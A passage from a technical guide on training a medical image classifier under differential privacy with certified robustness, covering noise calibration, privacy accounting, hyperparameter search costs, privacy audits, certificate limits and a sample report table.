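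This comparison provides little evidence about privately trained networks as the clinic would use them. The DP-SGD networks had ε between 3.25 million and 115 million, so their formal guarantee was meaningless. The smoothed classifier returned a label for every query without checking whether it could certify that label, so its results only measure how it performed against one attack.

Resistance to this attack also does not guarantee the privacy of training records, because an attacker who has the parameters, as the analysis of DP-SGD assumes, can query the network without smoothing. Robust Privacy also does little to stop someone from copying the model. When an attacker trained a second network on the smoothed classifier's answers, the copy's accuracy fell only along with the original's.

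*Robust Privacy* leaves to future work the task of combining its guarantee with differential privacy. A clinic that uses DP-CERT already gets both guarantees separately. But if a patient has an old scan in the training set and submits a new one, neither guarantee limits what an onlooker could learn from the two scans together.

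## Choosing, checking and reporting both budgets

Suppose the clinic has 50,000 private images, one per patient, and wants to fine-tune a pretrained classifier on them. Its targets are a training privacy budget of ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and predictions that stay the same under any change to an image with a 2-norm below 0.25. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, and Wu and colleagues used the same privacy budget and robustness radius on it, so their results can stand in for the clinic's.

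### Fixing both adjacency rules

For privacy, the clinic chooses add-or-remove adjacency, which most software assumes. If it wanted ε = 3 under replace-one adjacency, it could aim for half the μ, 0.36 instead of 0.72. The chosen δ, half of 1/50,000, is high, so the clinic should also publish μ. The μ guarantee rules out the all-or-nothing leaks that δ alone would allow.

For robustness, the adjacency rule must specify a norm, a distance limit and a pixel scale. Here, two images are adjacent if they are less than 0.25 apart in the 2-norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

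This is a small distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can shift each by 0.0045, about one of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. An attacker who concentrates it on one pixel can shift all three of its colours by 36 steps, which might leave a visible speck but can't turn black into white. In a 224 × 224 colour image, the attacker could shift fewer than 3% of the values by one step. Gabriel and Yusuf's attack on chest X-rays had a 2-norm of about 8, over 30 times the clinic's target.

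Preprocessing can change the scale on which the radius is measured without anyone noticing. Software for pretrained networks usually divides each colour by its standard deviation, which is around 0.22 for ImageNet photographs. If the software adds the smoothing noise after this step, a computed radius of 0.25 covers a change of only about 0.055 in the original pixels. Enlarging an image from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 by repeating pixels multiplies the 2-norm of any change by 7, so if the noise is added after enlarging, a radius of 0.25 covers a change of only about 0.036 in the original. The clinic should add the noise to the original pixels and treat all preprocessing as part of the classifier.

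### Calibrating the gradient noise

A common approximation for long DP-SGD runs is

μ = q√(T(e^(1/ρ²) − 1)),

where q is the sampling rate, T the number of steps and ρ the gradient noise multiplier. With q = 0.02 and T = 2,500, batches average 1,000 images and training passes over the data 50 times. Since q√T = 1, a target of μ = 0.72 requires e^(1/ρ²) = 1.518, which gives ρ ≈ 1.55.

The clinic can use this value as a starting point but not in a published claim. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues warn in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) that such formulas can understate the privacy loss. The formula treats the total loss over all steps as normally distributed, but the true distribution has a heavier upper tail, which determines ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. A rough correction for this skew gives ε ≈ 3.1 for the run, slightly over the target, and suggests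 that ρ ≈ 1.6 would meet it. The error grows as ρ falls. Wu and colleagues trained for only 10 passes, and with T = 500 the formula gives ρ ≈ 0.88, where the loss is about eight times as skewed.

A numerical accountant avoids the problem by computing the distribution of the privacy loss. Gomez and colleagues recommend using one to compute the full curve of false alarms against misses, then finding the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve shows no more privacy than the real curve. This μ is a strict bound. Their rule of thumb is that the Gaussian curve fits DP-SGD closely when ρ is at least 2 and T is at least 400. The clinic's ρ is below 2, so the clinic should check the fit, which the researchers' software also measures.

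Publishing μ also makes models easier to compare, because ε values at different δ can't be compared directly. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31).

The training code can break the guarantee even when ρ is right. The accountant assumes each step releases a noisy sum of gradients, but the code divides that sum by a batch size. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, point out that this divisor may depend on whether a patient is in the data. If the code divides by qN, where N is the number of records, one more record makes the noise slightly smaller. The difference is too small to detect in one coordinate, but a network may have millions of coordinates, which together reveal the size of the noise quite precisely.

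Wang and colleagues audited four published implementations on datasets of four and five records, and all four leaked more than the usual analysis allows. Datasets this small exaggerate the effect, but the researchers' calculations for 60,000 records still gave noticeably weaker guarantees for the three methods that divide by qN.

Recent versions of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, round qN down to a whole number. This rounding is especially bad for the clinic's settings, because removing one of 50,000 records changes the divisor from 1,000 to 999. The clinic can avoid the problem by fixing q at 0.02 and the divisor at 1,000 in advance, whatever the exact number of records. The division is then post-processing, and the accountant's ε applies.

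### Choosing σ and paying for the search

The target radius narrows the choice of smoothing noise, σ. Certifying a radius of 0.25 requires the winning class to receive about 98% of the votes at σ = 0.12, 92% at 0.18 and 84% at 0.25. Wu and colleagues tested no σ below 0.25, and their certified accuracy at this radius fell as σ rose, so the clinic might try all three values.

Each σ needs its own training run. If the clinic does all three runs on its patients' images, keeps the best model and reports ε = 3, it has not justified that figure, because three runs with μ = 0.72 have a total μ of √3 × 0.72 ≈ 1.25, or ε ≈ 5.7.

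Tuning hyperparameters without privacy can leak information about the training data, even if the final model is trained once with DP-SGD. Papernot and Steinke (2021) demonstrate this in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* with a simple classifier trained on 40 points. Adding eight outliers changed the best value of the classifier's one hyperparameter, so anyone who saw the chosen value could infer whether the outliers were in the data.

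Researchers often leave out the privacy loss from hyperparameter search. Wu and colleagues compared three learning rates and five clipping bounds on CIFAR-10 and reported ε = 3 without mentioning the search. This harms nobody when the images are a public benchmark, but on patients' images the combined privacy loss of the seven distinct runs would be ε ≈ 9.4. The search did matter for accuracy, since halving or doubling the learning rate or the clipping bound lowered clean accuracy by two to four percentage points.

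Choosing σ and the other settings on similar public images uses no privacy budget. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) proposes a method that saves privacy budget by removing the need to tune the learning rate, so it requires only one run.

If the clinic has to compare settings on its own data, it can split the budget. Three runs with μ ≈ 0.42 each compose to a total of 0.72, which requires ρ ≈ 2.5 under the approximation. The clinic may publish all three models.

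With many candidates, private selection uses less of the privacy budget. The clinic draws the number of runs at random, trains a randomly chosen candidate each time and releases only the best model. The number has to be random because releasing the best of a fixed number m of runs can cause a privacy loss as large as mε. For δ = 0, Liu and Talwar reduced the loss to 3ε in 2019, and Papernot and Steinke reduced it to 2ε.

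Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, applied Papernot and Steinke's bound to DP-SGD. Searches over runs with ε = 1, 2 and 4 had total budgets of 1.86, 3.59 and 6.79. By interpolation, a total of ε = 3 leaves about 1.66 for each run, or μ ≈ 0.42. Splitting the budget between three candidates leaves each run the same amount, so private selection gains nothing. It might also miss the best candidate, because one is the most likely number of runs under the distribution that gives 2ε. With 10 candidates, splitting would leave only μ ≈ 0.23 per run, and private selection would probably do better.

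Xiang and colleagues also attacked the whole search to measure how much it leaks. With an ordinary validation set and runs of ε = 1, the largest leak they could demonstrate was ε = 0.88, less than the budget of a single run. In an artificial worst case, they demonstrated a leak of up to 1.19. The budget of one run is therefore not a valid guarantee for the whole search, although the demonstrated excess was small.

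A clinic that needs a minimum certified accuracy may want to search for the smallest ε that achieves it. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) extends private selection to candidates with different budgets. If the released model came from a run with budget ε_i, the privacy loss for the whole search is roughly 2ε_i, even if other runs had larger budgets. The final ε depends on which model is released, and the clinic has to disclose that dependence.

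The scores used to choose the best candidate also come from patient records. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) describes how to account for this in a search over learning rates. It limits each validation record's loss to 5, counts every learning rate tried toward the privacy budget, and then trains privately once more on the training and validation records together. To choose σ, the clinic could count the validation images certified at radius 0.25 for each candidate σ. One record changes this count by at most 1, so adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10 gives μ = 0.1 per candidate. With 2,000 validation images, that noise shifts the measured accuracy by about half a percentage point.

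The clinic shouldn't claim that the selected σ is best for X-rays in general. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) shows that private selection can return a good model without identifying the best settings.

### What the privacy claim covers

The budget of ε = 3 covers only the 50,000 fine-tuning images. Wu and colleagues had already pretrained their network on ImageNet without a privacy guarantee, so the budget does not protect anyone in those photographs. Similarly, if a hospital had contributed a patient's scan to a public collection used for pretraining, fine-tuning with ε = 3 would not limit what the final model reveals about that scan.

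Failing to report pretraining also makes comparisons misleading. Gomez and colleagues reproduce De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at ε = 1, where accuracy was 94.7% with ImageNet pretraining and 56.8% without it. Much of the pretrained model's accuracy therefore comes from data that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, recommends stating the unit of privacy (such as a record or a person), who is trusted with the raw data, and which uses of the data the guarantee covers, including whether it covers tuning. The clinic's accuracy figures are another use of data. If its test images are private, publishing exact results reveals a little about them, and adding a little noise to the counts would fix this.

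The privacy guarantee also requires the gradient noise to be fresh and secret. Many researchers fix the random seed so that others can repeat an experiment, but anyone who has the seed may be able to regenerate the noise and subtract it. Noise can also repeat when researchers resume training from a checkpoint with the original seed or train two candidate models with the same seed. Subtracting one update from another that used the same noise cancels the noise.

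### Auditing the training code

In a privacy audit, the auditor attacks the training procedure to test the claimed ε. The auditor trains networks with and without a planted record, called a canary, and tries to tell which is which. If the attack has false alarm rate FP and miss rate FN, the definition of differential privacy implies

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FN)/FP).

An attack that detects the canary 30% of the time with 1% false alarms shows that ε is at least 3.4, so a claim of ε = 3 must be wrong. A result below 3 doesn't prove the claim, because a better attack might give a higher result.

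The number of training runs also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. With 100 networks trained on the canary and 100 without it, even perfect guessing establishes only ε ≥ 3.3 at 95% confidence. One-run audits avoid training hundreds of networks by planting many canaries in a single run. Earlier one-run audits reduced the evidence on each canary to a yes-or-no guess. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strength of that evidence and uses the approximately Gaussian distribution of its normalized sum to get a higher lower bound from the same run.

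The clinic shouldn't assume that its real ε is far below the proven one. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), audits of DP-SGD have come within 30% of the proven ε for a broad range of attackers, including strong ones that control a record's gradient. Leakage to weaker attackers can vary between models with the same ε. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that larger batches, higher learning rates and more steps, which researchers recommend for accuracy, increased measured leakage.

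For DP-CERT, the canary should be an image that enters the code before the code makes the noisy copies, so that the audit can detect if each copy is mistakenly clipped separately. With one noisy copy, that mistake would lower the effective ρ from 1.6 to 0.8, which raises μ to about 1.9 by the approximation above and ε from 3 to roughly 10. The audit would not detect it if the canary were inserted as a gradient after the clipping step. The clinic can run the audit on public images, because a fault in the code does not depend on whose images it processes.

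### Certifying the predictions

The clinic can use Wu and colleagues' settings of 10,000 noisy copies per image and an error probability of 0.001. The 100 copies used to pick the winning class must be separate from these, because the confidence limit is guaranteed only if the class is fixed before the count.

At σ = 0.25, to show that the true share exceeds the required 84.1%, the clinic needs an observed share of about 85.3% with 10,000 copies, 87.6% with 1,000 and 95% with 100. Using too few copies therefore lowers certified accuracy but doesn't invalidate the certificates. The certificates become invalid if the clinic puts the observed share into the formula instead of its confidence limit.

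The error probability applies to each certificate. A test set of 10,000 images would be expected to produce at most 10 false certificates, but a service that answers a million queries could issue 1,000. An attacker could also submit the same image repeatedly until it receives a false certificate. Lowering the error probability to one in a million raises the required share of 10,000 votes only slightly, from 85.3% to 85.9%.

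If the clinic saves computation by using the same 10,000 noise patterns for every image, an attacker who learns them can search for an image on which those patterns give a misleading vote. Drawing new noise for each query prevents this.

The report should count images on which the procedure abstains separately from wrong predictions, because a radiologist can review an abstention, but a wrong label may go unnoticed.

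### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Their main point is that a certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class stays the same, but does not show that the class is correct or the image unaltered. An attacker who changes an image enough can move it well inside the wrong class, where it can receive its own certificate. Researchers avoid this problem because they know the true labels of their test images, but the clinic will not know them for new scans.

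The certificate still limits what a small attack can do. If a submitted scan has a valid radius of 0.25 and someone altered it by less than that, the original scan would have received the same label. Over many scans like those in the test set, certified accuracy is also a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of that size, but neither guarantee covers larger changes.

Other kinds of change may fall outside the radius even when they look harmless. Cullen and colleagues mention rotations and shifts, which barely affect how an image looks but can change many pixel values. An attacker may also work in a different norm, so the clinic has to decide which changes an attacker could realistically make before choosing a norm.

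Cullen and colleagues also warn that publishing certificates can help attackers, because each radius marks a region where searching for an adversarial example is pointless. They recommend showing radii only to people with trusted access to the model. They also say that a missing certificate is the only reliable information the clinic can act on. That claim seems too strong if there is a real limit on the size of an attack, but it supports sending uncertified scans to a radiologist.

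Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is still an improvement, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences. They reject the argument that certificates are only for technical users at this stage, because people without that expertise may later rely on them. Both replies concern how people present and use certificates, not the mathematics. The clinic can address much of this concern by stating the norm, the radius and the share of images that fail to reach that radius.

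### The report

The clinic should never quote one ε for both guarantees. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.25 means tolerating μ = 1, which corresponds to ε_r ≈ 4.4 at δ_r = 10⁻⁵. Because the two adjacency rules differ, readers can't compare this number with the training budget or add the two. Most readers will find σ and the radius more useful than ε_r.

The table below is a filled-in report for the example. The accuracy figures come from Wu and colleagues' DP-Stability model on CIFAR-10, which has the same privacy budget and σ. They trained for 10 passes instead of 50 and do not state ρ, so a run with the table's settings would give somewhat different results.

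| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training privacy budget | ε = 3, δ = 10⁻⁵, μ ≈ 0.72 |
| Privacy adjacency | Add or remove one image; one image per patient |
| Gradient noise | ρ ≈ 1.6, q = 0.02, T = 2,500; final ε from a numerical accountant |
| Data covered | The 50,000 fine-tuning images; ImageNet pretraining data not covered |
| Tuning | All settings chosen on public images, at no privacy cost |
| Audit | Lower bound on ε from public images, with the number of runs and type of canary; not yet run |
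| Robustness budget | Radius 0.25, μ = 1 (ε_r ≈ 4.4 at δ_r = 10⁻⁵) |
| Robustness adjacency | Two images less than 0.25 apart in the 2-norm; original pixels, scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Smoothing noise | σ = 0.25, in training and at inference |
| Clean accuracy, without smoothing | 88.53% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 | 41.6% |
| Average certified radius | 0.246 |
| Abstentions | Not published by Wu and colleagues; the clinic must count them |
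| Sampling error | At most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate per image; about ±1 point on certified accuracy from testing 10,000 images; variation between training runs unknown |
| Inference cost | 10,100 network evaluations per certified image, which can run in parallel |
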